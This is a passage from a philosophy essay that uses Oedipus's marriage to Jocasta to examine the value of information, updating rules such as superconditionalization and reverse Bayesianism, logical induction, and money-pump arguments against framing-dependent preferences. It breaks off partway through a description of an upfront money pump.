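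The remaining question is whether he should have thought harder or asked. Hacking and Pettigrew both address it with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Judged by your own beliefs and preferences, free information never makes your later decision worse on average, and it makes the decision better if some answer you consider possible would change your choice. When getting information takes money or effort, you ought to get it if the expected improvement is worth more than the money or effort.

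Good's theorem gives a figure for how much asking is worth to Oedipus. At his credence of 0.01, marrying Jocasta without asking is worth 89, as before. If the shepherd would tell him the truth, he would marry her if she isn't his mother and decline if she is, which gives 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99. The answer is therefore worth 10 units of utility, and he ought to go to the shepherd's hut if the journey would lower his utility by less than that. The value of the answer rises with his suspicion to a peak of about 91 at a credence of 1/11, where he is undecided about the wedding. It falls after that because he would decline without asking, so the answer helps him only if she isn't his mother, which becomes less likely as his suspicion grows.

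Pettigrew applies the same calculation to reasoning, which takes time and effort. Oedipus could see without effort that if Jocasta is his mother, then Jocasta and his mother are always in the same place, so he has no excuse for missing it. A logic teacher has less excuse for doubting a textbook law than a first-year student, for whom the proof is hard work. This explains how we can criticise ignorance without calling the ignorant person's credences incoherent. If Oedipus marries without taking an easy walk to ask, his mistake is failing to ask, and his two ticket prices are as coherent as before.

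However, this method measures the value of asking by the agent's own credences. If Oedipus gave no credence to Jocasta's being his mother, the shepherd's answer would be worth nothing to him. Personal Probabilism permits him to have zero credence in this, because the weight on an open world can be zero. Oedipus is therefore hardest to criticise this way when he is most complacent. We could still say that he has ignored what the drunk told him at the banquet in Corinth, but that is a fault in how he treats evidence, and his betting prices alone would not reveal that fault.

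## Working out what changes when the identity is learned

Suppose that Oedipus doesn't ask, marries Jocasta, and later hears the truth from the shepherd. The value to him of being married to her falls from 89 to −1000. Only his credences have changed, not his utilities, although he seems to want something different. He has always given −1000 to "I marry Jocasta, who is my mother" and 100 to "I marry Jocasta, who is not my mother". Each description settles everything he cares about, so nothing the shepherd says gives him a reason to revise either number.

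| | Credence that she is his mother | Value of being married to Jocasta |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shepherd speaks | 0.01 | 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1000) = 89 |
| Afterwards | 1 | 0 × 100 + 1 × (−1000) = −1000 |

The 89 was an average of two utilities. A modeller who entered it as the utility of "marriage to Jocasta" would have to record a change of taste when Oedipus learns from the shepherd that she is his mother.

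Some people's tastes really do change. Imagine a man who wants this particular woman, and so gives 100 to both descriptions. If he learns that she is his mother, he will recoil and give the first −1000. His desire before he learns this and his horror afterwards are as strong as Oedipus's.

### A marriage sold and then annulled

A trader who knows who Jocasta is sells Oedipus the marriage for 80 coins, each worth one unit of utility. Oedipus accepts because the marriage is worth 89 to him at that point. After the shepherd has spoken, the trader offers an annulment for 900 coins, which would leave Oedipus as if he had never married. If Jocasta is his mother, he accepts because getting out of the marriage is now worth 1000 to him, and he ends up single and 980 coins poorer. If she isn't, he has no use for the annulment and is 100 − 80 = 20 better off.

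The first case looks like a money pump, since he has paid 980 to end where he began. But at his credence of 0.01 the whole arrangement has an expected gain of

0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (−980) = 19.8 − 9.8 = 10.

Oedipus could therefore see the trader's full price list before the wedding and still accept. He would even be glad that the annulment was on it, because the marriage alone would bring him an expected 89 − 80 = 9. A money pump needs a loss that the agent can foresee when it knows all the offers, but he foresees a probable gain.

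If the trader sells on these terms to every bridegroom, Oedipus has had bad luck. If the trader picked him out because of his birth, he has lost to someone better informed and, as with the two tickets, could protect himself if he knew he had been picked for that reason. If p is his credence that he is the bride's son, the arrangement is worth 20 − 1000p, which falls to zero when p is 0.02. He should therefore refuse if he thinks the trader is more than about twice as likely to make the offer to a bride's son as to anyone else.

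The man who will recoil makes the same two purchases and loses the same 980. But if he can foresee his reaction, he will want to avoid being offered the annulment. By his present utilities, he would lose 900 coins and a wife worth 100 by accepting it, so the prospect of being tempted by it is worth 0.01 × (−1000) = −10. He would pay up to 10 coins for the trader's promise never to offer it, whereas Oedipus would pay nothing. We can therefore distinguish a change in what agents want from a change in what they know by asking whether they would bind themselves against a later trade.

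A loss over time does reveal incoherence when an agent's plan for responding to news conflicts with its present credences. *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization* (Staffel and De Bona 2023) gives an example that fits Oedipus late in the play. Suppose his credence is 0.8 that Jocasta is his mother, and 0.4 that she is his mother and Thebes will exile him. His credence in exile, given that she is his mother, is then 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. But he plans to have a credence of only 0.4 in exile if he becomes certain that she is. A trader then makes him three offers at prices Oedipus thinks fair.

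1. For 0.40, Oedipus buys a ticket that pays 1 if Jocasta is his mother and Thebes exiles him.
2. For 0.08, he buys a ticket that pays 0.40 if she is not his mother.
3. If he becomes certain that she is his mother, he sells for 0.40 a ticket that pays 1 if Thebes exiles him.

He spends 0.48 in both cases. If she isn't his mother, he gets 0.40 back. If she is and he learns it, he has received 0.40, and the first and third tickets cancel. Either way he loses 0.08, and the trader needs to know only his credences and his plan. By contrast, he loses from the marriage and annulment in only one of the two states.

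### What finding out is worth, and who would rather not

Oedipus could have avoided the loss of 980 by asking first. The answer is worth 10 to him when the marriage is free. At the trader's price of 80, he can expect 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 if he asks first, so the answer is worth 10.8 without an annulment and 9.8 if he can buy one.

Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility, has a short proof. Let the possible answers be E₁ to Eₙ, and let a stand for any available act. Then

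maxₐ Σ Cr(Eᵢ) · EU(a | Eᵢ) ≤ Σ Cr(Eᵢ) · maxₐ EU(a | Eᵢ).

On the left, the agent has to choose one act to cover every answer, while on the right it hears the answer before choosing. The act that was best on the left is still available after each answer, so the right-hand side can't be smaller. For Oedipus, the two sides are 89 and 99. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the reasoning past Good's 1967 paper to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a neglected 1931 article by Hosiasson.

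The answer need not be conclusive. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to evidence that only shifts the agent's credences. Suppose a seer has a 0.05 chance of raising Oedipus's credence to 0.2 and will otherwise lower it to zero. At 0.2 he would call off the wedding, so consulting the seer gives him 0.95 × 100 = 95, which is 6 more than he would get otherwise. If the seer could never raise his credence above 1/11, consulting the seer would be worth nothing, because Oedipus would marry her whatever he heard.

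Some people would nevertheless pay not to be told. The table shows what a free, truthful answer before the wedding would be worth to four men who have a credence of 0.01 and would otherwise never find out.

| Who is asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|
| Oedipus, who dreads marrying whoever is his mother | +10 |
| A man who wants this woman and always will | 0 |
| A man who wants this woman but will recoil if he learns the truth | −1 |
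| A man who minds the presentation and, once told, could think of her only as "my mother" | −1 |

The last two men expect 100 from the wedding if they don't learn the identity. If they ask, there is a 0.01 chance that they will refuse a marriage they now value at 100, so each would give up as much as 1 to stay ignorant. The third man would do so to prevent a change in his preferences that would lead him to refuse a marriage he now wants. The fourth cares about his own thoughts, which the answer would change, so learning it could itself make him worse off.

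Neither man is a counterexample to the theorem, which assumes that the agent will choose by its present utilities and that learning the answer is not itself bad for the agent. It also assumes that asking doesn't change the consequences of the available acts, as it would if questioning the shepherd started a rumour that led to Oedipus losing his throne. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible theories of how agents should decide when they can't put exact numbers on their beliefs or desires, Good's result doesn't carry over to them.

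So paying to stay ignorant doesn't prove that someone is incoherent. In the play, Jocasta works out the truth before Oedipus does and begs him to stop asking. Her advice makes sense if a couple are already married and can't separate, and knowing would only make them more miserable. But if a man could still call off the wedding, insists that he cares only about whether the bride is his mother, and pays to avoid a free answer, we have good reason to doubt his account of what he wants.

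### Updating on an identity

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) treats learning as discarding personally possible worlds, which gives Oedipus a way to revise his other credences once he finds out who Jocasta is. In the five-world model built with List's method, the shepherd's news eliminates the three worlds in which Jocasta is not Oedipus's mother. If Oedipus already had a credence in "Jocasta is my mother", he can conditionalize on it. His credences in the two remaining worlds then increase to sum to 1 while keeping their ratio, as they would if he had learned an ordinary fact about the weather.

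But he may never have formed a credence in that sentence. Suppose he has priced only the two tickets on who is in the palace, at 0.80 for Jocasta and 0.10 for his mother. For such cases Pettigrew proposes superconditionalization, in which we find weights on the open worlds that reproduce the agent's credences, delete the worlds that the news rules out, and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. One set of weights that fits both prices gives 0.008 to the world where Jocasta is his mother and is in the palace, and 0.002 to the world where she is his mother and is out. With these weights, after the news he should have a credence of 0.8 both that Jocasta is in the palace and that his mother is.

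Other weights fit the same prices. If those two worlds had 0.002 and 0.008 instead, with adjustments elsewhere, his credence would end up at 0.2 for both. Superconditionalization permits either result, but he can't keep one credence for Jocasta and another for his mother. Pettigrew shows that a plan for responding to news avoids a guaranteed loss over time if and only if it has this form. Some other arguments for conditionalization don't extend to these cases, because they require the agent to have had a credence in every world beforehand.

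Staffel and De Bona object that Pettigrew's argument considers only the worlds that remain possible after the news. Oedipus relies on the word of two old servants, who could be wrong. In the example about exile, suppose he becomes certain that Jocasta is his mother when she isn't, and makes all three trades. He loses 0.68 if Thebes exiles him but gains 0.32 if it doesn't, so his bad plan no longer guarantees a loss. Michael Rescorla had found a remedy for ordinary conditionalization. Applied here, it calls off the third trade if Jocasta turns out not to be his mother, and Oedipus then loses 0.08 whatever happens. Staffel and De Bona give an argument for superconditionalization that also covers the worlds Pettigrew's leaves out. They admit that their argument would also require people to update on obvious logical falsehoods if they became certain of them, and they leave open whether the result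 is still a theory of rationality.

Pettigrew doesn't say which worlds a particular message should eliminate. Fusco's rule for spoken messages, Sentential Conditionalization, is that someone who learns a sentence should conditionalize on its diagonal. If a messenger tells Oedipus "Jocasta is Epicaste", then under this rule his credence that she is his mother should rise from 0.01 to 1. If he instead conditionalized on the proposition that this woman is herself, his credence would stay at 0.01, because that proposition is true in every world.

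Fusco argues that a rule without the diagonal would sometimes require knowledge the agent can't have. In the Sleeping Beauty experiment, researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty on Monday. They wake her again on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails, after erasing her memory of Monday. Suppose it is Tuesday and she thinks "I am awake today". Her thought is about Tuesday, when she is awake only if the coin landed tails. If she had to conditionalize on being awake on Tuesday, she would have to be certain of tails, even though she can't tell what day it is. The diagonal gives her a credence of 1/3 in heads.

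Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that how somebody learns a sentence can matter as well. Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. If a sign merely tells you that it's not the case that neither did, your credence that both did should be 1/3. If you see one coin land heads and can't tell whose it is, while the other is still in the air behind a curtain, it should be 1/2. If you catch two glimpses of a coin showing heads, which may or may not be the same coin, it can be higher still. Yablo's rule, active conditioning, considers everything the observation might have shown you:

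new Cr(H) = Σ new Cr(the observation showed e) × old Cr(H given that it showed e).

Yablo doesn't discuss identities, but the rule applies to them easily. Suppose Oedipus has a credence of 0.01 that Jocasta is his mother and 0.19 that an old nurse in the palace is. A herald announces that it is one of the two. His credence that it is Jocasta rises to 0.01/0.20 = 0.05. The wedding is still worth 45, so he goes ahead. Suppose instead that he learns it is one of the two by overhearing a woman confess behind a door, and he is half sure that the voice was Jocasta's. His credence should then be 0.5, which makes the wedding worth −450, so he calls it off.

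An orthodox Bayesian will say that the sound of the voice was part of Oedipus's evidence, and that he should conditionalize on all his evidence. Yablo accepts that one can always describe the evidence so that this works, but doubts that anyone has prior credences about such complicated descriptions. We needn't settle this to judge Oedipus. An observer who wrote down only "he learned that it was Jocasta or the nurse" would think Oedipus had broken the rule for updating, but on either view the observer would have left out something relevant.

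### A possibility that had never occurred to him

These rules tell Oedipus what to do when he eliminates a possibility. If it has never occurred to him that Jocasta could be his mother, he values marrying her at 100. When somebody raises the possibility, he eliminates no worlds, but he has to divide one outcome into two and assign a credence to the new possibility.

The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, which Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced in 2013. Under this principle, when people become aware of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the possibilities they already had in mind should stay the same. Suppose Oedipus was 0.9 confident that Merope was his mother and 0.1 confident that his mother was some other woman in Corinth. If he now gives Jocasta 0.01, the other two should fall to 0.891 and 0.099, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. The principle doesn't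 determine how much probability he should give Jocasta.

News often rules out one possibility while adding another. The messenger from Corinth reveals that Merope is not Oedipus's mother and that the baby came from a herdsman of Laius, so his mother may be from Thebes. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) extends reverse Bayesianism to such cases by allowing ordinary conditionalization among the old possibilities. Suppose Oedipus had divided the 0.1 between a noblewoman (0.06) and a servant (0.04). With Merope ruled out, he might give Jocasta 0.5. He should then divide the rest between the noblewoman and the servant in their old ratio of three to two, giving them 0.3 and 0.2.

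Growing awareness also allows a new kind of exploitation. Oedipus values marrying Jocasta at 100 coins, so he buys the marriage contract from a trader for 95. The trader then asks whether Jocasta might be Oedipus's mother. Oedipus gives this a credence of 0.01, which lowers the contract's value to him to 89, and he gladly sells it back for 90. He is single again and 5 coins poorer, whether or not Jocasta is his mother. The trader only had to raise a possibility that Oedipus hadn't considered, and didn't need to know whether it was true.

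This is a sure loss, but it doesn't show that Oedipus was incoherent. Gustafsson's condition requires that the agent know the whole plan in advance, and nobody could explain this plan to Oedipus without raising the possibility he had overlooked. He would then have valued the contract at 89 from the start and refused to pay 95. Even if the trader said only "I shall soon tell you something that makes you want to sell this for 90", Oedipus would have a good reason not to buy.

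A cautious person might expect surprises of this sort. Karni and Vierø's original theory did not include beliefs about becoming aware, but *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that they and others later added them. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) represents what an agent hasn't thought of with placeholders called "shadow propositions". When the agent becomes aware of new propositions, each one replaces a different placeholder, and the agent can discard any state with too few placeholders. Oedipus has reason to include at least one placeholder, since the oracle avoided his question about his parents. If he had been certain that there was nothing left to think of, he would have given the trader's question probability zero, and ordinary conditionalization can't handle events with probability zero.

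### Losing repeatedly on provable identities

Some identities can be learned by proof alone, given enough time. Two computer programs, f and g, might always produce the same number by different methods. "The output of f" and "the output of g" then refer to the same number, but someone who hasn't found the proof may price bets on them differently. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of what such a reasoner's prices should be like over time.

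"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner must buy and sell at the listed price every day. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the output of f is even" at 0.80 and "the output of g is even" at 0.10. Each day a trader sells one share in the first and buys one share in the second, which brings in 0.70. Until a proof that f and g have the same output appears, the trader might owe 1 on every share sold and collect nothing on those bought, a loss of 0.30 a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about 30. From then on, the shares cancel in every world consistent with the published theorems, and the trader's profit grows by 0.70 a day for as long as the reasoner keeps the same prices.

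Garrabrant and colleagues say a trader exploits the market if the plausible values of its holdings have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Roughly, a trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades grows no faster than some power of the number of days. They prove that a computable logical inductor exists and that its prices settle in the long run to coherent probabilities. The prices of the two sentences about f and g must therefore converge.

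A logical inductor can also put a high price on identities that haven't been proved yet. Suppose there is an endless series of provable identities, f(1) = g(1), f(2) = g(2) and so on, which are quick to write down but take longer and longer to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the inductor's price for the nth identity, on day n, approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof arrives much later. Otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced identities, wait for the proofs, and profit without limit.

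The criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books. A logical inductor may lose money while it is still learning, and the theory gives no useful limit on how long that takes. But it can't lose an unlimited amount to a trader that exploits a simple pattern. This is a sensible standard for mathematical ignorance because a reasoner violates it by failing to learn, not by failing to know everything at the start. The shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), calls it a partial solution.

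Logical induction as it stands doesn't apply to Oedipus, because deduction can't prove that Jocasta is his mother. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the sentences in the market could describe observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image, but they leave this for later work. An extended version might learn from the shepherd's testimony, though they haven't shown how it would treat an identity that someone can learn only by observation.

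Logical induction is also not a theory of preference. It assigns prices to sentences that pay 1 or 0, and doesn't cover how much an agent should want what a sentence describes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) comes closer to a theory of preference, with agents that face an endless series of choices and receive a reward between 0 and 1 after each. Such an agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must test it repeatedly, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of its promises. The agent also must not overestimate its rewards on average. If some option always guarantees a certain reward, such an agent learns to get at least that much on average, so it avoids Dutch books in the long run.

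These agents learn which options bring the most reward, but the rewards are numbers supplied from outside. The theory therefore gives no way to decide whether a wedding under the name "Jocasta" should be worth more than the same wedding under the name "Epicaste". Its guarantees also require many chances to learn, and Oedipus marries Jocasta only once.

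## Judging preferences that remain after the identity is known

The man who cares how a marriage is presented already knows that Jocasta is his mother. He still values marrying "Jocasta" at 100, staying single at 0, and marrying "my mother" at −1000, so whether he accepts the marriage depends on how it is described. Unlike Oedipus, he can't blame his losses on ignorance, so more information can't help him.

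Most economists and psychologists would call him irrational whether or not anyone could take his money. He violates the requirement of extensionality, because his ranking of the wedding changes with its description. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1982 that this requirement is so basic to rationality that we hardly notice it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments had shown how often people violate it, still called it "normatively indispensable" in 1986. The requirement is plausible because a shopper who buys beef labelled "25 percent lean" but refuses beef labelled "75 percent fat" will usually feel foolish on learning that the labels mean the same. But the man with the marriage contract doesn't feel foolish, even though he has been told that his descriptions refer to the same wedding.

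### Orwell, Agamemnon and Macbeth

Schick, who defended the scholar in the dean's office, rejected extensionality. In *Understanding Action* (1991), he argued that an agent's reason for acting includes how it understands what it would be doing, as well as its beliefs and desires. His example is George Orwell, who went to Spain during the civil war to fight fascists. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers, and didn't shoot. He still believed that the man was a fascist and still wanted to fight fascists, but he now thought of shooting him as shooting a fellow creature, which he didn't want to do.

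A critic could answer that Orwell had noticed another fact, that the soldier was helpless, and that he didn't want to shoot helpless people. An ordinary belief and desire would then explain why he didn't shoot. Still, Orwell never doubted that the fascist and the fellow creature were the same man, so he wasn't confused in the way Oedipus was.

Bermúdez discusses the same case in a 2020 book, which Ivanković (2022) reviews in *José Luis Bermúdez, Frame It Again*. According to the review, Bermúdez thinks that Orwell can keep both ways of seeing the soldier after he has decided what to do, and that the one he didn't act on will leave him with mixed feelings. Bermúdez calls these ways of seeing frames. Sometimes people don't realise that two frames present the same outcome, and once they find out, they ought to bring their preferences into line, as Oedipus does when he hears the shepherd. At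 other times people know all along and still value the outcome differently under each frame. Bermúdez argues that this can be rational too, and that in some situations a person would be less rational if they didn't do it.

His main example is Agamemnon, who commands the Greek fleet on its way to Troy. The wind has dropped, the ships can't sail, and a prophet tells him that the goddess Artemis demands the sacrifice of his daughter Iphigenia. Bermúdez gives him two preferences:

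- He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

Bermúdez calls preferences quasi-cyclical when someone prefers A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome framed in two ways. Agamemnon, who knows that he would follow Artemis's will by murdering his daughter, has such preferences. So does the man with the marriage contract, with staying single as B.

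In Macbeth's case, each option can be framed in two ways. If he spares King Duncan, he does his duty as a kinsman and host, but backs away from fulfilling the witches' prophecy. If he kills Duncan, he murders his king, but bravely takes the throne. Macbeth prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, and prefers taking the throne to backing away.

Bermúdez begins his defence by claiming that people always choose between framed outcomes, because nobody can consider an outcome without thinking of it in some way. This is easy to miss in decision theory, which starts from a finished list of acts and outcomes. A real person has to draw up the list, and which reasons they notice depends on how they look at the situation. For example, murdering a king seems like a good idea only to someone who is thinking about the throne. So a person who wants to consider every reason has to try several frames.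 An Agamemnon who thought only about obeying the goddess would have consistent preferences, but Bermúdez thinks he would have failed as a reasoner, because he would have missed what was terrible about sacrificing his daughter. In a complicated enough situation, no wider frame brings all the reasons together, and the person ends up with different preferences under different frames. Bermúdez counts these preferences as rational because careful thought produced them.

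He doesn't accept every frame. His minimum requirement, quoted in Dohrn (2024), *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, is that frames must not contradict each other or rest on false beliefs. "Jocasta" and "my mother" meet this requirement, since both apply to the woman.

An outcome's value to us need not change with the way we think of it, even if we always think of it in some way. Every photograph of a house shows it from one side, but the house has the same price whichever side is shown. So the argument depends mostly on Bermúdez's claim that people sometimes can't combine the reasons from different frames.

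He finds the same pattern in everyday life. Someone at a party prefers another drink to a clear head tomorrow, but prefers having resisted temptation to another drink, and knows that resisting would give her the clear head. If she thinks of turning down the drink as resisting temptation, she can act on a preference she really has. In another example, two people whose car is stuck in a snowdrift can each dig or stay inside. If only one digs, the digger gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both dig, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. A person who thinks about what "I" will get most prefers to stay inside while the other digs. If the same person thinks about what "we" will get and cares about fairness, they most prefer that both dig.

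These examples show that reframing is useful, but not that anyone should keep both sets of preferences. Dohrn points out that the woman at the party could stop preferring the drink once she thinks of refusing it as resisting temptation. If she continues to prefer the drink under the other frame, she still has the problem she was trying to solve. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, adds that if resisting temptation is valuable, the outcome had that value from the start, and the woman had left it out of her calculation.

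### What to make of someone who is torn

Bermúdez restated his case in a journal in 2022, and 27 commentaries appeared with it. Fisher, in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022), objects that the agents in the examples know too much for the defence to work. Agamemnon knows that both of his descriptions fit the same outcome, so he can think about that outcome neutrally, perhaps simply as Iphigenia's death. His preferences need not be limited to the framed versions, and he ought to work out whether her death is better or worse than failing the fleet.

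Bermúdez replied to his critics in *Frames and rationality* (2022). In a passage that Dohrn quotes, he says that some reasons have force only within a frame, so stepping back from the frame weakens them. Someone who ranked the outcome neutrally would then have ignored some reasons. Bermúdez concludes that a rational agent can have more than one ranking that takes as much into account as possible, because some reasons can't be considered together.

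Dohrn finds it unclear whether this is a point about psychology or about what people ought to do. The prospect of a hangover loses its force at a party, but that doesn't make it a bad reason to stop drinking. Bermúdez needs to show that a person who steps back makes a mistake, which seems hard in the case of the man with the marriage contract. That man can think of the wedding as "marrying Jocasta, who is my mother", which mentions both the woman he loves and the fact that horrifies him. Oedipus values the wedding at −1000 under that description. If this man can't say how he values it under the same description, he hasn't finished thinking about the wedding. Agamemnon's case is harder because obedience to a goddess and love for a daughter may not be comparable on a common scale, but a single description can still mention both.

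Other critics accept that Agamemnon is torn but deny that he has conflicting preferences. According to Dohrn, the philosopher Francesco Guala thinks that Agamemnon has conflicting desires and must resolve them before he has a preference. Lau thinks that Agamemnon's preferences hold only when other things are equal. A person who prefers coffee to tea may still choose tea if the coffee is watery and overpriced. Agamemnon prefers failing the fleet to murdering his daughter if nothing else is at stake, but in this case something is. Lau thinks that once Agamemnon has taken everything into account, he can reach a single verdict that doesn't depend on how the sacrifice is described.

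On this reading, many people whose preferences seem to depend on presentation would be quite ordinary. A man might say that he wants to marry Jocasta and that he doesn't want to marry his mother, and mean only that each fact about the wedding matters to him. We can check by asking for his overall verdict. If it is the same under either description, he either has Oedipus's kind of preference or wants this woman regardless. The reading doesn't help a man who prefers "Jocasta" to "Epicaste", because the two names don't give him different facts to weigh.

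Pettigrew offers two other accounts in *Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* (2022). On the first, preferences record which act the agent thinks better, and Agamemnon thinks neither is better. Dohrn describes this as indifference, while Pettigrew's title suggests that Agamemnon's preferences are incomplete. If Agamemnon were exactly indifferent, offering him a gold coin to sail would make him prefer sailing, but it probably wouldn't if he can't compare the two acts. On the second account, preferences summarise what an agent is disposed to do, and the agent has one consistent set of preferences at a time but moves between sets. Macbeth prefers killing Duncan when he does it, and prefers not to have done it when he regrets it.

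Bermúdez takes Macbeth's regret as a sign that he had both preferences all along. He thinks of preferences as psychological states, so a person can have one without acting on it. Dohrn agrees that people can have preferences they never act on, but answers that a change of preference, or a desire that the murder left unsatisfied, would explain the regret equally well.

Dohrn's own objection uses Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*. Valjean can give himself up to save a man who faces punishment in his place, or stay hidden and keep supporting a town that depends on him. He spends a night looking at the choice in different ways. Dohrn accepts that this is a rational way to prepare for a decision, and that it might even make quasi-cyclical preferences rational in one respect, because they respond to all the reasons. But preferences also have to guide action. Bermúdez himself says that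 cyclical preferences are irrational because the agent prefers something else to whatever it chooses. If Valjean's preferences are quasi-cyclical, then whatever he does, he knows that he prefers the alternative under some frame. Dohrn reports that Bermúdez suggested in correspondence that actions in such cases may not be fully conscious, deliberate and voluntary. That would explain how people manage to act, but it makes the actions harder to call rational.

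Perhaps the agent acts on whichever frame is most prominent at the time. Pettigrew reads Bermúdez this way, and Dohrn objects that the choice would then depend on accident. It could also depend on someone else. When Macbeth decides to go no further with the murder, Lady Macbeth tells him nothing new about Duncan, but she calls Macbeth a coward and describes the killing as something a man would dare to do, and he changes his mind. A trader who could change which frame is prominent for the agent could charge the agent money to switch options.

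### A money pump made of descriptions

Suppose the man with the marriage contract acts on whichever description he heard last and values a coin at one unit of utility. He already holds the contract when the trader arrives.

1. The trader describes it as a contract to marry his mother and offers to cancel it for 1 coin. He would rather be single, so he pays.
2. The trader offers him a contract to marry Jocasta for 1 coin. He would rather marry Jocasta than be single, so he pays.
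3. The trader remarks that he now has a contract to marry his mother.

The man has the same wedding ahead of him but 2 fewer coins. The trader can offer to cancel the contract again, and after ten rounds the man will have lost 20 coins. A greedier trader could charge almost 1000 coins for each cancellation and almost 100 for each new contract.

Oedipus could lose two coins on marriage contracts in much the same way, but a trader could plan that only by knowing more than Oedipus did. This man knows that both contracts are for the same wedding, so the trader has no better information than he does.

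This case also differs from the pump in the dean's office because the scholar agreed to every change of contract, while this man never agrees to the third step. If the trader offered to change "Jocasta" to "my mother" as a trade, he would refuse, because he values the wedding much less under the second description. If we count framed outcomes as separate items, his preferences don't form a cycle. He values the items at 100, 0 and −1000, and he moves from the first to the last only because the trader redescribes the wedding.

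Ivanković suspects that agents with quasi-cyclical preferences could end up in such loops if those preferences moved them to act and they could reverse their choices. He notes that most of Bermúdez's examples concern undecided people, and wonders whether they have only "quasi-preferences", meaning considerations that bear on a decision. If so, the trader can't start the money pump, because someone who is still considering what to do won't pay at the first step. Agamemnon's choice also allows only one round, since he can't buy Iphigenia back.

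### Whether the trader took something away

The man might reply that his money bought him something, a marriage under the name "Jocasta", and that the trader then took it away. Lau allows for this reply by including frames in the objects of choice. In his example, a project will succeed only if the person approaches it with the right mindset, such as seeing stress as helpful, so the person should choose between packages of a project and a mindset. Packages with different mindsets are different objects, so someone can prefer one to the other without violating extensionality. The man could similarly say that he bought the wedding together with a way of thinking about it.

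On this view, the trader resembles a neighbour who plays the trumpet until you pay him to stop. You could pay him every night and still have coherent preferences, because anyone who dislikes something can lose money to a person who threatens them with it. The man should also be willing to pay up to 2 coins to keep the trader from mentioning his mother, because after each mention he has to pay 2 coins to cancel the contract and buy it back under the other name.

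However, this reply commits him to more than he may have noticed. If he cares about the words on the contract, the trader's remark hasn't changed them, and he has no reason to cancel. If he cares about his own thoughts, he has to allow for the fact that he knows who Jocasta is and will often remember it without any help from the trader. Suppose that the value of the marriage is an average over the time he spends thinking of her in each way. If he thinks of her as his mother for a fraction q of the time, the marriage is worth

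(1 − q) × 100 + q × (−1000) = 100 − 1100q.

This is zero when q is 1/11, the same as the credence at which Oedipus is undecided. If he expects to think of her as his mother a tenth of the time, the marriage is worth −10, and he shouldn't buy the contract at any price. A man who really cares about his thoughts would therefore price the contract by how long he expects the pleasant description to last. If he pays every round as if it will last forever, he is making an avoidable mistake.

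The money pump is most damaging to a man who says that he cares only about whom he marries, not about words or thoughts. By his own account, the trader's remark changed nothing that matters, so he paid 2 coins for nothing. To make the same objection to a man who does care about the description, we would first need a principle for individuating outcomes under which the two framed weddings are the same outcome.

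### Seeing the remark coming, and choosing one's own words

Foresight helps him much as it helped the scholar. Suppose he knows that the trader will go through the three steps once and then leave. When the trader offers him the contract to marry Jocasta, he foresees that he will end up thinking of it as a contract to marry his mother, so he refuses and stays single. He has spent 1 coin, but he is rid of a marriage he didn't want under the description he expected to be left with. For this to work, he has to judge the contract by the description the trader will use last, not by the one in the current offer.

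Oedipus could also refuse to let the trader choose the description. When the trader offers to cancel the contract to marry his mother, Oedipus can answer that he has a contract to marry Jocasta, and keep his coin. Bermúdez's account of self-control assumes that people can choose how they describe an outcome, since the woman at the party chooses to think of a clear head as having resisted temptation.

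But if the man can always switch to the description he likes better, the wedding is worth 100 to him however others describe it. He will behave just like the man who wants this particular woman, and presentation will no longer affect what he does. Bermúdez shouldn't welcome this solution, because an Agamemnon who dealt with his dilemma by thinking only about obeying Artemis would be the narrow reasoner whom Bermúdez criticises for missing half of the situation.

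He could keep both frames in mind, as Bermúdez recommends. Then the trader can't change his mind by mentioning his mother, because he was already thinking of her. But he has to decide about the wedding with both descriptions in view, as Fisher said he should. If he reaches a verdict, he will stick to it whichever description the trader uses. If he can't reach one, the trader can't start the money pump, but his preferences don't settle what he should do. So the trader can make money only from someone who attends to one description at a time and lets the trader pick it.

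### Taking the fee first

The repaired pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, works against a scholar who foresees every offer, because the scholar pays at the start. It requires three options, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. It doesn't apply directly to the man who prefers marrying "Jocasta" (A) to staying single (B), and staying single to marrying "my mother" (C), because he prefers A to C.

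A shorter version does work if his choices depend on how the question is worded. He holds a contract that uses the name "Jocasta", and its wording will stay the same whatever happens. The trader tells him the whole plan in advance.

1. The trader will ask whether he wants to pay 1 coin to settle the matter and marry Jocasta.
2. If he says no, the trader will ask whether he would rather be single than marry his mother, and will cancel the contract for free if he says yes. If he says no again, he keeps the contract and pays nothing.

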